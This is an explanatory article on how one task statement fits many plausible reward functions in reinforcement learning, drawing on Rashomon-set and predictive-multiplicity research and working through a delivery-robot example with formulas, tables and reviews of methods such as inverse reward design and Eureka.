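# Many plausible reward functions for one stated task: how to sample them, compare the behaviour they produce, and learn what was meant

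## Why one task statement fits many reward functions

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error, moving toward the behaviour that earns the highest total of numerical rewards. A person has to write the reward function, the rule that calculates those rewards, and usually starts from a task statement, which is a sentence in ordinary language about what the agent should do. Most task statements can reasonably be translated into several reward functions, and agents trained on different ones can behave differently.

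Statisticians have encountered a similar problem with prediction models. One data set often supports many models of about the same accuracy, and those models can give opposite predictions about the same person. Over the past 25 years, researchers have worked out how to define the set of good models, sample from it and measure how much the models in it disagree. Much of this work can be applied to reward functions by treating each one as a possible reading of the task statement. A designer trains an agent on each plausible reward function and looks for situations where the agents behave differently. Some of those differences will point to a question about intent, meaning what the person wants from the task, including anything the task statement leaves out.

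### From rewards to behaviour

Researchers usually describe the agent's situation as a Markov decision process. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists its five parts. The states are the situations the agent can be in. For a robot in an office building, a state might consist of its position, the positions of people nearby and whether it still has the parcel. The actions are what the agent can do in a state. The transition probabilities give the chance of each next state after an action. For example, a door may or may not open when the robot tries it. The reward function R assigns a number to each step, and the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count compared with earlier ones.

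A policy, written π, is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. Following a policy from start to finish produces one run, a sequence ξ of states and actions, and the total reward over that run is its return. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) gives the formula:

$$J(\xi, R) = \sum_{t=0}^{H} \gamma^t \, R(s_t, a_t)$$

Here $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the state and action at step t, and H is the last step. With γ = 1 every step counts equally, while with γ = 0.9 a reward ten steps away counts about a third as much as an immediate one. Because chance affects what happens, the value of a policy, $J(\pi, R)$, is its average return over the runs it could produce. Training searches for the policy with the highest value.

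Regret measures how far a policy falls short of that. It is the return lost by following π instead of the best policy:

$$\text{Regret}_R(\pi) = \max_{\pi'} J(\pi', R) - J(\pi, R)$$

The subscript matters because regret is defined only relative to a particular reward function, and a policy with zero regret under one reward function can have high regret under another. The training procedure does not check whether R was the right reward function.

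### A robot, a parcel and three routes

Suppose someone tells a delivery robot to bring a parcel quickly without disturbing anyone. The building offers three routes. Route A takes 60 seconds and passes 3 people, route B takes 90 seconds and passes 1, and route C takes 150 seconds and passes none. A designer turns the sentence into a reward of minus 1 for each second and minus w for each person passed, with no discounting, so that the return of a trip is

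$$J = -(\text{seconds}) - w \times (\text{people passed})$$

The weight w is a price: the number of seconds of delay worth accepting to avoid passing one person. Three designers pick three prices.

| Weight w | Return of A | Return of B | Return of C | Best route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | −75 | −95 | −150 | A |
| 20 | −120 | −110 | −150 | B |
| 100 | −360 | −190 | −150 | C |

The best route changes at the values of w where two routes have equal returns. Routes A and B tie when 60 + 3w = 90 + w, which gives w = 15. Routes B and C tie when 90 + w = 150, which gives w = 60. The robot should take A when w is below 15, B when it is between 15 and 60, and C when it is above 60. The regret from a wrong guess depends on whether the guess is too low or too high. If the person's true w is 100 and the robot takes A, the regret is 210. If the true w is 5 and the robot takes C, the regret is 75.

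A careful reader could not be sure of w from the sentence alone. It is defensible to read "without disturbing anyone" as an absolute condition, which only route C meets. But that reading assumes that passing a person disturbs them, and on a day when every route has somebody on it, the robot would have no permissible way to deliver anything. Many people who say "without disturbing anyone" would be annoyed to find their parcel still in the post room for that reason. They had some trade-off in mind, or would have had one if asked, but did not state it.

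The request also doesn't specify how to measure disturbance. One designer might count the people passed. Another might subtract a single penalty w for any trip that passes anybody, because the request was about disturbing *anyone*. The returns then become −60 − w for A, −90 − w for B and −150 for C. Route B is now worse than A at every weight, and the best route switches directly from A to C at w = 90. So the two designers can disagree about B in a way that adjusting the weight won't fix. A third designer might count the seconds spent within earshot of a desk and get different returns again.

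A task statement can leave open cases that nobody pictured, such as whether approaching the parcel's recipient counts as a disturbance, or how the robot should handle a fire alarm or someone asleep on a sofa. A reward function has to cover all of them, because training requires a number for every step in every state the robot reaches, and the formula will produce one whether or not its author considered the case. I think the deepest reason for the mismatch is that the designer has to replace a partial description with a complete one, and must get the missing parts from somewhere other than the task statement.

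*Systemizing Multiplicity* (Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi, 2025) reviews 80 papers on equally good models and sorts developers' decisions into intentional ones, made with an understanding of their effect; conventional ones, made out of habit or convenience; and arbitrary ones, such as the choice of a random seed. It adds that most real decisions mix all three. Designers fill in the missing parts of the robot's reward with the same kinds of decisions. A penalty of 1 per second is a convention, and a designer who sets w to 20 may have thought hard about office life or may have just picked a round number.

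Testing may not reveal the difference. In an empty building no route passes anyone, so the returns are −60, −90 and −150 whatever the weight, and all three robots take route A. An engineer who tests them at night will see them behave identically, even though they will take three different routes when people are in the building at nine the next morning.

### The Rashomon effect

Breiman (2001) called the prediction version of this problem "the multiplicity of good models" and named it after *Rashomon*, Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film in which four witnesses give incompatible accounts of the same event. *Revisiting Rashomon* (D'Amour, 2021) quotes his definition, which is that a class of functions often contains "a multitude of different descriptions" with about the same minimum error rate.

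Models with similar accuracy can differ in how much they depend on a given variable. In *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained seven kinds of model to predict loan defaults from the same 23 variables. Test accuracy ranged from about 70% to 74%, and most of the models were within two points of one another. They then scrambled one variable at a time to see how much each model depended on it. Scrambling the variable for how much revolving credit a borrower was using raised the error measure of a logistic regression by 23% but did not change that of another, slightly more accurate model. Rudin and colleagues link the effect to noise, because the data cannot single out one model when outcomes depend partly on chance, as loan defaults do.

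The set of all such models is the Rashomon set. Write F for the class of models under consideration, L(f) for the error of model f, and L* for the lowest error any model in F achieves. For a tolerance ε, the set is

$$\mathcal{R}_\epsilon = \{\, f \in F : L(f) \le L^* + \epsilon \,\}$$

In words, it holds every model whose error is at most the best error plus ε. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, instead measure the margin from the error of a chosen reference model, such as a rule a hospital already uses. A mediocre reference lets more models into the set. In either version the analyst chooses ε. Nobody can list the whole set for neural networks, so researchers train a number of networks and keep those with low enough error.

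Predictive multiplicity occurs when models in the Rashomon set give conflicting predictions for the same case. Researchers commonly measure it with two quantities, which *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues, 2026) traces to Marx, Calmon and Ustun. Both compare a baseline model $h_0$, typically the one somebody intends to use, with the other models in the set over n cases $x_1, \dots, x_n$.

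Ambiguity is the share of cases whose prediction at least one competing model would change:

$$\alpha = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_{h \in \mathcal{R}_\epsilon} \mathbf{1}\{h(x_i) \ne h_0(x_i)\}$$

Discrepancy is the largest share of cases that any single competing model would change:

$$\delta = \max_{h \in \mathcal{R}_\epsilon} \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\{h(x_i) \ne h_0(x_i)\}$$

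The symbol $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ equals 1 when the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. The formulas differ only in where the maximum is taken, but this can change the result. For example, suppose three models compete with a baseline that decides on ten loan applicants. The first competitor reverses the baseline's decisions on applicants 1 and 2, the second those on 2 and 3, and the third only the decision on 4. Four of the ten applicants could get a different decision from another model, so ambiguity is 40%. No single replacement would change more than two decisions, so discrepancy is 20%. Ambiguity is relevant to an applicant who wants to know whether their own result was a matter of luck, and discrepancy to a bank about to replace its model.

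### How often equally good models conflict

Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025) measured the conflict in medical imaging in *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*. They trained 50 networks for each combination of four network designs and five data sets (abdominal CT scans, blood cells, breast ultrasound, retinal scans and chest X-rays). They trained another 500 for a separate comparison of model sizes, for 1,500 in total. Networks within a combination had the same training data, settings and starting weights, except in the last layer, where the starting values were set at random for each network.

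All but two of the networks in the main experiment were statistically indistinguishable from the best in their group, by a test based on 95% confidence intervals, but they still gave different diagnoses for some images. The 50 networks gave conflicting predictions for 1.2% of blood cell images with the most consistent design, and for 50% of breast ultrasound images with the least consistent. The diagnosis for half of those ultrasound images could therefore depend on a random number drawn before training began.

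The upper figure needs some care because the ultrasound test set has only 156 images. With so few, the test could distinguish a network from a best network that erred on 7% of them only if the first erred on about 18%. "Equally good" there partly means that there was too little data to tell the networks apart. Lockfisch and colleagues also ran a stricter test, which compares two networks image by image, and it separated many more of them. For one design on the abdominal scans, only 12% of the other networks still passed as equal to the best. The number of networks that count as equally good therefore depends a good deal on the test used. In the X-ray results, the networks agreed on some diagnoses that were wrong, so agreement among good models doesn't prove that they are right.

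Models can also conflict much less than their number suggests. In *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, Singh and Castillo (2026) assembled 78 similarly accurate rules for scoring released prisoners in Catalonia, which put quite different weights on the same facts. Two rules drawn at random gave the same prediction for a random person 91% of the time, and nearly 70% of people got the same prediction from all 78. Two yes-or-no models that each err on 30% of cases could disagree on 60% of them, if they never err on the same case. In Catalonia the errors largely overlapped, and the rules disagreed about people close to the threshold between the two labels. Singh and Castillo also required that a worse record never lower a person's score and that error rates be similar across groups, and they suggest that these requirements may have reduced the disagreement.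 If they are right, requirements beyond accuracy can remove a good part of the conflict between models.

Nor does a bigger set have to contain more conflict. Apicella and colleagues trained pools of 100 networks and varied one source of chance at a time. On tables of data, changing the starting weights tended to produce smaller Rashomon sets than reshuffling the order of the training examples did, yet the smaller sets had the higher ambiguity. The delivery robot shows how this can happen. A thousand reward functions with weights between 61 and 1,000 all lead to route C, while three with weights of 5, 20 and 100 lead to three different routes. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*

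A 2026 paper similarly found that a small set of models was enough to estimate ambiguity well, provided the models differed in both training data and settings.

When two predictive models disagree, the disagreement can be used to correct them. *Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice* (Behzad, Casacuberta and colleagues, 2025) tests a procedure that starts with two models that assign different probabilities to the same people. It groups the people for whom the first model's estimate is clearly higher. Suppose the first model puts their average risk of an illness at 40% and the second at 20%, and 38% of them turn out to have had it. The second model was wrong about this group, so the procedure corrects it and looks for the next group. On five standard data sets, the pairs of models ended up almost identical. The procedure needs recorded outcomes, but a delivery log records only the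 seconds taken and people passed, not what the person wanted. The lack of such a record also makes a Rashomon set harder to define for rewards than for predictions.

### Alike in testing, different in use

The examples so far concern models that give conflicting outputs on cases much like their training data. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, studied what happens when conditions change. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training conditions. Which of these models it returns is arbitrary, but the choice may matter a great deal once the model is in use.

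Underspecification differs from a more familiar kind of failure, in which the training data lead every copy of a model to the same defect. D'Amour and colleagues cite a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied on the ink marks surgeons draw around suspicious spots. The marks predicted cancer in the training data, so any model that made full use of those data would have relied on them. Under underspecification, one copy may learn something sound and another a shortcut, even though both get the same test score.

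Their experiment covered image recognition, medical imaging, language processing and prediction from health records. For each system, the researchers trained several versions, usually identical except for the random seed, and confirmed that they scored about the same on the ordinary test. They then ran stress tests of behaviour the ordinary test does not measure, such as accuracy on pixelated photographs or whether a prediction changes with the gender of a pronoun. D'Amour later reported that the versions varied substantially more on the stress tests than on the ordinary ones, sometimes by a factor of ten. For example, a medical imaging model's sensitivity to camera type depended on the seed.

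For the robot, the empty building serves as the ordinary test and the occupied building as the stress test. The parallel isn't perfect, because the networks differed by chance, while the robots differ because their designers chose different weights. But the definition of multiplicity that Ganesh and colleagues propose covers both cases. Two models exhibit multiplicity if they match, within set margins, on every agreed measure of performance but differ by more than a set margin on some other measure that matters. The models don't have to be predictors, so the agreed measure could be delivery time in an empty building, and the other measure could be the number of people passed on a weekday. Ambiguity and discrepancy would then count situations in which policies act differently.

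Breiman suggested averaging over the competing models. D'Amour agrees that averaging makes predictions more stable but doubts that it addresses the underlying issue, because where versions varied widely on a stress test, the averaged model could do worse than the best single version. D'Amour would rather improve how people set up the problem, with more precise requirements, domain knowledge and better data. For the robot, that means testing it in a corridor with people in it and asking whoever sent the parcel which route they would have wanted.

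## Deciding which reward functions count as plausible

To build a Rashomon set, a statistician compares each model's predictions with what happened and counts the errors. A request to bring a parcel quickly without disturbing anyone includes no recorded outcomes to check a reward function against. The designer therefore has to choose a substitute for the error before assembling the plausible set, meaning every candidate reward function that fits the task statement and the other evidence about the task.

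Statisticians face some similar choices when they define a Rashomon set. *Be Intentional About Fairness!* (Dai, Ravishankar and colleagues, 2025) lists four: what counts as a model, when two models are distinct, how to measure accuracy and which model is best. *Rashomon in the Streets* (2025) notes that researchers usually tailor the definition to the purpose of their study. Reward functions lack a measure of accuracy. A designer can instead have somebody read the code, score the trained agent, compare the reward's ranking of sample runs with a person's, or work backwards from an existing draft.

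### Reading the code

The quickest test is to show a person or a language model the task statement and the candidate's code, and ask whether the code is a reasonable interpretation of the task. This requires no training, so it can cover thousands of candidates, and it catches gross errors. For example, any reader would reject a reward that adds 20 points for each person the robot passes. They would probably accept penalties of 5, 20 and 100, and they would be right to, because the task statement doesn't rule out any of them.

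However, it is hard to predict behaviour by reading a reward function. In *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025) asked 11 reinforcement learning practitioners to choose between pairs of reward functions for a small grid game. They could consult an expert's ranking of 12 sample runs. In 65% of the choices, they picked the reward function that trained the better agent, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Six of the 11 did no better than chance. One wrote that it was "very hard to just look at the reward function and guess" the outcome.

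A current language model may well do better than these participants, but the delivery robot's route depends on the building as well as on the code. The robot takes route A with a weight of 14 and route B with a weight of 16, and a reader couldn't predict that change from the two formulas alone.

### Scoring the trained policy

A task metric is the nearest equivalent of a prediction error. It is a number F that measures how well a trained agent did the job. The designer trains an agent on each candidate R, scores the resulting policy $\pi_R$, and keeps the candidates that come close to the best score F*:

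$$\mathcal{P}_\epsilon = \{\, R : F(\pi_R) \ge F^* - \epsilon \,\}$$

This has the same form as the Rashomon set and tests what the agent does, but it takes a lot of training time. In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) had a language model write rewards for a racing game in which a production-level agent takes about ten days to train on one graphics processor and a dozen PlayStation 4 consoles. They cut training to a fifth of that time during the search. A reward that correctly represents the task can also score low because the learning algorithm trains poorly on it, so the rewards that remain may be the ones that suit that algorithm.

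A more basic problem is where F comes from. As Ma and colleagues point out, a metric is not necessarily easier to design than a reward. Suppose the robot's designer scores delivery time and allows 10 seconds of slack. Only weights below 15 survive the filter, and every surviving agent takes route A. If the designer instead counts the people the robot passes and allows no slack, only weights above 60 survive, and every surviving agent takes route C. In both cases, the designer's choice of metric settled how many seconds of delay are worth accepting to avoid disturbing one person, and the filter then removed the disagreement that the exercise was meant to find. Because the surviving agents behave alike, the designer could easily conclude, wrongly, that the request was clear all along.

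The racing study had to make this kind of choice for the task "win races while obeying standard motorsport racing rules and maintaining good sportsmanship". Ma and colleagues scored finishing position, but placed an agent last if it spent too long touching other cars or off the track. They set both limits at the highest values among five agents trained on an expert-written reward. This is a sensible way to set the limits, though they acknowledge that it favours the expert's reward. But it counts an agent as a good sport if it touches other cars for no longer than an earlier agent did, so a reward that taught the agent to leave its rivals room in a corner would score no higher for doing so.

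Language models can also write the metric. Eureka, an earlier system, uses a language model to write and refine reward code, but Cardenoso and Caarls (2025), in *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks*, object that it relies on a human-engineered "oracle" to score the results. In their own system, a language model derives metrics from a description of the task, and three separately written evaluators vote on the best candidate. This saves labour, but each evaluator still relies on an interpretation of the task, and the majority vote discards the cases where the interpretations conflict, which are the ones of interest here.

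Even simple instructions leave room for more than one metric. For a simulated robot arm told to "Open the cabinet door", Cardenoso and Caarls checked the results by counting the time steps in which a drawer was open past a set distance. An arm that opens the drawer early and holds it there outscores one that opens it later, even if the user doesn't care how soon it opens. They also tried replacing their system's own metrics with the human-written ones. The average speed of a simulated ant told to run as fast as possible then rose from 5.3 to 7.0 on new random seeds. The final score was that same speed, so the comparison favoured candidates that the human metric had selected.

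A metric is safer when it measures only what nobody disputes, such as whether the parcel arrived. Every weight passes that test, so the metric leaves the trade-off between speed and disturbance undecided.

### Ranking sample runs

Someone who can't put a price on being disturbed may still be able to say which of two trips went better. Muslimani and colleagues turn such judgements into a score, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. A person compares pairs of runs (or pairs of gambles over runs), the candidate reward ranks the same pairs by average return, and the coefficient measures how well the two rankings agree:

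$$\sigma = \frac{P - Q}{\sqrt{(P + Q + X_0)(P + Q + Y_0)}}$$

P is the number of pairs that have the same order in the person's ranking and under the reward, and Q is the number that have opposite orders. $X_0$ is the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and $Y_0$ is the number tied only in the person's ranking. A score of 1 means complete agreement, and −1 means complete disagreement. The formula is Kendall's tau-b, a 1945 statistic for comparing rankings.

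Muslimani and colleagues give the example of a driving reward that assigns 10 to a safe trip, 0 to staying parked and −50 to a crash. A gamble with a 90% chance of a safe trip and a 10% chance of a crash has an average return of 4, so the reward ranks it above staying parked, but most people would rather stay parked. These four options form six pairs, and the reward's ranking matches most people's on the other five pairs. Subtracting the one disagreement from the five agreements and dividing by the six pairs gives a score of about 0.67.

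In the delivery robot example, suppose the sender likes route C best, then B, then A. The coefficient is −1 for weights below 15, −0.33 between 15 and 30, 0.33 between 30 and 60, and 1 above 60. If the sender had compared only A with B and chosen B, every weight above 15 would score 1, but some of those weights would favour route B and others route C. A few comparisons can therefore narrow the plausible set without reducing it to one interpretation, and a designer can choose further comparisons to distinguish between those that remain.

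The calculation requires varied runs, but it doesn't require a trained agent for each candidate or a known true reward. When the building is empty at night, every weight ranks the three routes identically, so comparing night-time trips would reveal nothing about w. To get varied runs, Muslimani and colleagues suggest collecting them from agents partly trained on different rewards.

Their 11 practitioners also chose between rewards with and without the coefficient. The share of correct choices rose from 65% to 93% with the coefficient, and to 95% with a chart of the two rankings as well. Average mental workload on a seven-point scale fell from 3.19 to 1.96 with the coefficient and to 1.83 with both. However, the researchers used the game's task metric both to generate the "expert" ranking that participants worked from and to decide which choices were correct. The study therefore shows that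 the coefficient helps people match a known standard, but not whether it can recover a preference that nobody has written down.

A follow-up, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026), used real judgements that one of the researchers made on 148 pairs of video clips from a simulated moon landing. Eleven practitioners each tuned eight reward weights, and six of them saw the coefficient. Agents trained with the tuned weights touched down on the pad 63% of the time for those six and 20% for the other five. The standard errors are 18 and 20 percentage points, so the size of the benefit is very uncertain.

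The number of comparisons needed seems to depend on the task. In the grid game, which has only 16 squares, coefficients from 12 ranked runs closely tracked those from 1,200. In the racing game, Ma and colleagues needed about 100 comparisons before the coefficient was comfortably better than guessing at predicting which reward would train the preferred agent. They never collected more than 40 in their main experiments, so they doubt that filtering by the coefficient helped much.

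Ten people who knew the game also judged pairs of races. They agreed with each other 78.5% of the time, and the judgments of a model using both video and driving data matched theirs 74.1% of the time. So two people with the same task statement disagreed about which agent had done better roughly one time in five. The set of plausible reward functions derived from one person's ranking may therefore differ from the set derived from another's.

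### Working back from a draft

Often a designer has already written a reward function. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposed treating that draft as evidence about what the designer wanted instead of as its definition. The paper assumes that designers tend to write drafts that lead to good behaviour in the environment they have in mind. Such a draft may provide little evidence of what the designer wants in other environments.

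They consider rewards of the form $w^\top\phi(\xi)$, a weighted sum of features of a run, such as its seconds and the people passed. Write $w^*$ for the true weights, $\tilde w$ for the draft's weights and $\tilde M$ for the environment the designer had in mind. The chance that the designer writes a particular draft is

$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*, \tilde M) \propto \exp\!\Big(\beta\; \mathbb{E}\big[\,w^{*\top}\phi(\xi) \;\big|\; \xi \sim \pi(\cdot \mid \tilde w, \tilde M)\big]\Big)$$

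The expectation is the average true return of the runs an agent produces when it follows the draft. The number β measures how good the designer is at picking drafts with a high expectation. At β = 0 the designer picks at random, and at a high β the designer almost always picks one of the best drafts.

Bayes' rule turns this around, from the chance of a draft given the true weights to the chance of the true weights given a draft:

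$$P(w^* = w \mid \tilde w, \tilde M) \propto \frac{\exp(\beta\, w^\top \tilde\phi)}{\tilde Z(w)}\, P(w)$$

Here $\tilde\phi$ is the average feature count of the runs the draft produces, and P(w) is how likely the weights seemed beforehand. $\tilde Z(w)$ sums the same exponential over every draft the designer could have written. Without dividing by it, weights that give every run a high reward would appear likely whichever draft the designer wrote.

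Suppose the robot's designer wrote a weight of 20 but could also have written 5 or 100, and each was equally likely beforehand to be the true weight. Suppose also that β is 0.1. If the true weight is 20, writing 5, 20 or 100 leads to route A, B or C, with true returns of −120, −110 and −150 respectively. The probabilities of writing these weights are then proportional to $e^{-12}$, $e^{-11}$ and $e^{-15}$, or 27%, 72% and 1%. Repeating this for the other true weights gives the following.

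| True weight | Chance of writing 20, with people in the building | Probability after seeing the draft | Probability if the designer pictured an empty building |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 12% | 14% | 33% |
| 20 | 72% | 84% | 33% |
| 100 | 2% | 2% | 33% |

In an empty building, every draft sends the robot along route A. The designer had no reason to prefer one draft to another, so the choice of 20 gives no evidence about the true weight. The probabilities also depend on β. With β at 0.01, those in the third column become 32%, 35% and 33%. A designer who keeps every candidate with at least a 10% chance would now keep the weight of 100, but would drop it under the column's original probabilities.

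Computing $\tilde Z$ exactly requires solving a planning problem for every possible draft. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues approximated it by sampling drafts, or by treating the draft as a set of demonstrations of the behaviour it produces. They then sampled weights from the inferred distribution and had the agent choose the path with the best worst case across the sample. Maximising the average return would have been equivalent to using the average weights, which ignores the uncertainty.

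"Inverse Reward Design" tests its method in a grid world called Lavaland. The designer expects dirt, grass and a target, and writes a reward for reaching the target quickly while avoiding grass. The training map is 70% dirt and 30% grass, but the test map also contains 5% lava, which the designer never considered. An agent that follows the written reward literally could go straight through the lava. Because the weight on lava makes no difference to behaviour in training, the inference can't determine what it should be, and some of the sampled weights penalise lava heavily. The cautious agent therefore goes around it.

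In a harder version, the agent had no indicator for lava and saw only 50 noisy numbers per square. The cautious agent still avoided lava when the designer had fitted the reward directly to those numbers. All the methods did worse when the reward relied on a terrain classifier, which could mistake lava for the target.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that such an agent avoids good surprises as well as bad ones, and would steer around a pot of gold. The method also assumes that the candidates include something close to the true reward and that designers' errors are independent, but real designers share blind spots. If everyone who writes a delivery reward counts the people passed and nobody thinks of noise, the inference will miss noise too. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) still uses the basic idea, modelling the true reward as unknown and the written one as an approximation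 to it.

### When no reward function fits

One can also start from the behaviour. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, consider tasks defined as a set of acceptable policies. A reward function expresses the task exactly if the acceptable policies all have the same value and every other policy has a lower one. In a looser version, the acceptable policies may differ in value, as long as each is within ε of the best and has a higher value than every unacceptable policy.

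If the sender accepts routes B and C but not A, the exact version requires B and C to tie, which happens only at w = 60. The looser version requires only that both beat A, which they do at every weight above 30. Another sender might accept A or C but not B, because they think the robot should either hurry or avoid disturbing anyone. Route A beats B only when w is below 15, and C beats B only when w is above 60. No weight meets both conditions, so the plausible set is empty.

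The sender's wish is coherent, and a different form of reward can express it. With a single penalty of 90 for disturbing anyone at all, A and C both return −150 and B returns −180.

Abel and colleagues prove that for some tasks no Markov reward works, whatever its form. A Markov reward depends on the current state, the action and the next state, but not on earlier history. One of their examples is "always move the same direction" on a grid. A smaller example shows why. An agent has two states and two actions, and a policy is acceptable only if it uses a different action in each state. There are two such policies. If both are optimal, then either action is optimal in either state, so the unacceptable policies that use the same action in both states are optimal too. An instruction to pick one side of the corridor and stay on it would give the robot the same problem. A designer could get around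 it by including the chosen side in the state.

Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions. Under nearly every condition, some of these sets had no matching reward function. They provide an efficient algorithm that finds a matching reward function or reports that none exists. They also show that a task can have a suitable reward function in each of several environments without having one that works in all of them.

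A Rashomon set normally avoids this problem because it always contains the best model. Keeping every reward within ε of the best candidate also always leaves at least one reward, even when no candidate does what the person wants. Abel and colleagues' approach can reveal when no candidate is good enough, but only if somebody can list the acceptable policies, and a person who could do that would have little left to clarify about what they want.

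### Same behaviour or same evidence

In *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (December 2025), Gross, Betten and Spieker apply the Rashomon effect to agents differently. They define a Rashomon set as policies that behave identically and differ only internally. They computed an optimal policy for a simulated taxi that has to complete five jobs without running out of fuel, and trained 100 neural networks to imitate it, each from a different random seed. Using a verification program, they then found every state each network could reach and with what probability. Eighty-two networks behaved identically and always finished the five jobs, but they relied on their inputs to different degrees. Fuel, for example, was the second most important input for some and the third for others.

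The networks learned by imitation, so no reward function was involved. With reward functions, the designer holds the evidence about the task fixed and lets behaviour vary, because behaviour is what affects the people in the corridor. If two candidate reward functions lead to the same behaviour in every situation, the designer has nothing to ask the sender about, however much the networks differ internally.

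The taxi experiment shows that policies that behave identically in one test can behave very differently in another. Gross and colleagues took five of the matching policies and asked for seven jobs instead of five. The policies' chances of finishing were 0%, 100%, 0%, 18% and 94%.

### How the test and the tolerance change the set

The robot's set of plausible reward functions depends heavily on the test and how strictly the designer applies it. The table omits ties at the boundaries unless the test requires one.

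| Test | Tolerance | Weights that pass | Routes taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery time | Within 10 seconds of the best | Below 15 | A |
| Delivery time | Within 30 seconds of the best | Below 60 | A, B |
| People passed | Equal to the best | Above 60 | C |
| People passed | Within 1 of the best | Above 15 | B, C |
| Sender ranks C, B, A | Coefficient of 1 | Above 60 | C |
| Sender ranks C, B, A | Coefficient of at least 0.3 | Above 30 | B, C |
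| Sender accepts B and C | B and C must tie | Exactly 60 | B, C |
| Sender accepts B and C | B and C may differ | Above 30 | B, C |

None of these settings keeps all three routes. To keep them all, the delivery-time test would need a tolerance of 90 seconds, which is longer than the fastest trip.

In prediction, a small increase in the tolerance ε can greatly enlarge the Rashomon set. For a data set of 1,000 loan applicants, Dai and colleagues calculated that raising ε from 0.5 to 2 percentage points of accuracy increases the set from about 5 × 10⁶⁵ models to 6 × 10¹¹⁹. They count every possible labelling of the applicants as a model, including many that no ordinary algorithm would learn. Nearly all of these models fall just within the tolerance, so a random sample consists mostly of marginal ones. When Dai and colleagues sampled only linear models, the average one used about 40% of the tolerance.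 A wide tolerance on rewards could similarly fill the set with marginal candidates, depending on which forms of reward the designer allows.

*Horizon-Constrained Rashomon Sets for Chaotic Forecasting* (2026) describes a trade-off in which too small a tolerance discards genuinely different models and too large a tolerance lets in noise. Forecasters can look for a good tolerance by checking results against data. In one experiment in *Unique Rashomon Sets for Robust Active Learning* (2025), the average test accuracy of the models in the set rose until the tolerance, ε, reached 0.016 and then fell. A reward designer has no test accuracy to check, but can repeat the filtering at several tolerances and record the one at which each new behaviour appears. When the tolerance is on delivery time, route B appears at 30 seconds and route C at 90, and the sender can say whether waits of that length would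 be acceptable.

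## Drawing a sample of candidate reward functions

A plausibility test can only accept or reject the reward functions it is given. This hardly matters for the robot's weight w, because a designer can try every whole number from 1 to 200 and will find all three routes. But nobody can list every form that a penalty for disturbance might take. The designer has to draw a sample, usually from a language model or other people, and each source repeats some readings of the task statement and misses others. A reading missing from the sample can't show up later as a difference in behaviour.

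How often a reading appears in the sample is weak evidence of whether it is right. If 14 of 16 candidates penalize the robot for each person it passes, that may only reflect how the source usually writes reward functions.

### Language models that search for one winner

The usual way of getting reward code from a language model goes back to Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *EUREKA*. Their system works in rounds:

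1. GPT-4 reads the task description and the simulator's source code, and writes 16 reward functions independently of one another.
2. A reinforcement learning algorithm trains an agent on each reward function that runs.
3. A human-written task metric scores the agents.
4. The system writes a "reflection" on the best-scoring reward, which is a text listing the value of each reward term, and of the metric, at intervals during training.
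5. GPT-4 reads the winning reward and the reflection, and writes 16 mutations of it. A mutation might change a weight, replace a formula or add a term.

The system runs five searches from scratch, each lasting five rounds. In total it writes 400 reward functions for a task and returns one. The returned functions outperformed rewards written by experts on 83% of 29 simulated robot tasks.

The first round is the useful one for a study of multiplicity. Across the five searches, GPT-4 wrote 80 candidates in that round, before any score could influence it. From the second round on, it writes each candidate by modifying an earlier winner, so the candidate keeps whatever reading of the task the metric favoured. With delivery time as the metric, the later rounds would mostly produce better ways of taking route A. Ma and colleagues found that two rounds of 16 candidates trained better agents than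 32 first attempts, so mutation makes sense when the goal is a high score. Someone who wants to know what the task statement leaves open should stop after the first round and keep every candidate that runs and fits the statement, including those whose agents score badly.

Eureka's best rewards often differed considerably from the experts' rewards. On nine of the tasks, Ma and colleagues calculated the generated reward and the expert's reward at every step of an agent's training, then correlated the two. Most correlations were weak, and they tended to be weaker on harder tasks. A few were negative even though the generated reward trained the better agent, including −0.30 for a robot arm opening a cabinet and −0.26 for a robot hand turning an object.

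Two rewards can have a low correlation and still favour the same behaviour. Suppose one delivery reward subtracts 1 for each second and 20 for each person passed, as the trip happens, while another subtracts the same total on arrival. Every trip has the same return under both, but the correlation between the two rewards over the 60 seconds of route A is −0.03.

The robot hand's reward also seems to contain a mistake. One term should measure how far the object is from its target orientation, but the formula can give an object half a turn away the same score as one in the target orientation. Ma and colleagues offer this reward as an example of a design principle that may run counter to human intuition. It may equally be a mistake that happened to train well, and any large sample of generated code will contain some mistakes of that kind.

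Later systems changed how candidates are selected. In the Gran Turismo study, Ma and colleagues (led by a different Ma) had a language model write ten rewards a round for four rounds. The system trained agents on five of each ten, and a model that can interpret video compared the agents in pairs. A person then commented on the winner before the next round. *Text2Touch* (Field, Yang and colleagues, 2025) applied Eureka's loop to a robot hand that turns objects by touch, using five language models and four prompt styles. It generated 2,000 rewards and ran full training only with the best reward from each of the 20 combinations of model and prompt.

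| System | Rewards written | Of these, in a first round | Rewards returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eureka, per task | 400 | 80 | 1 |
| Gran Turismo, per run | 40 | 10 | 1 |
| Text2Touch, per model and prompt | 100 | 20 | 1 |

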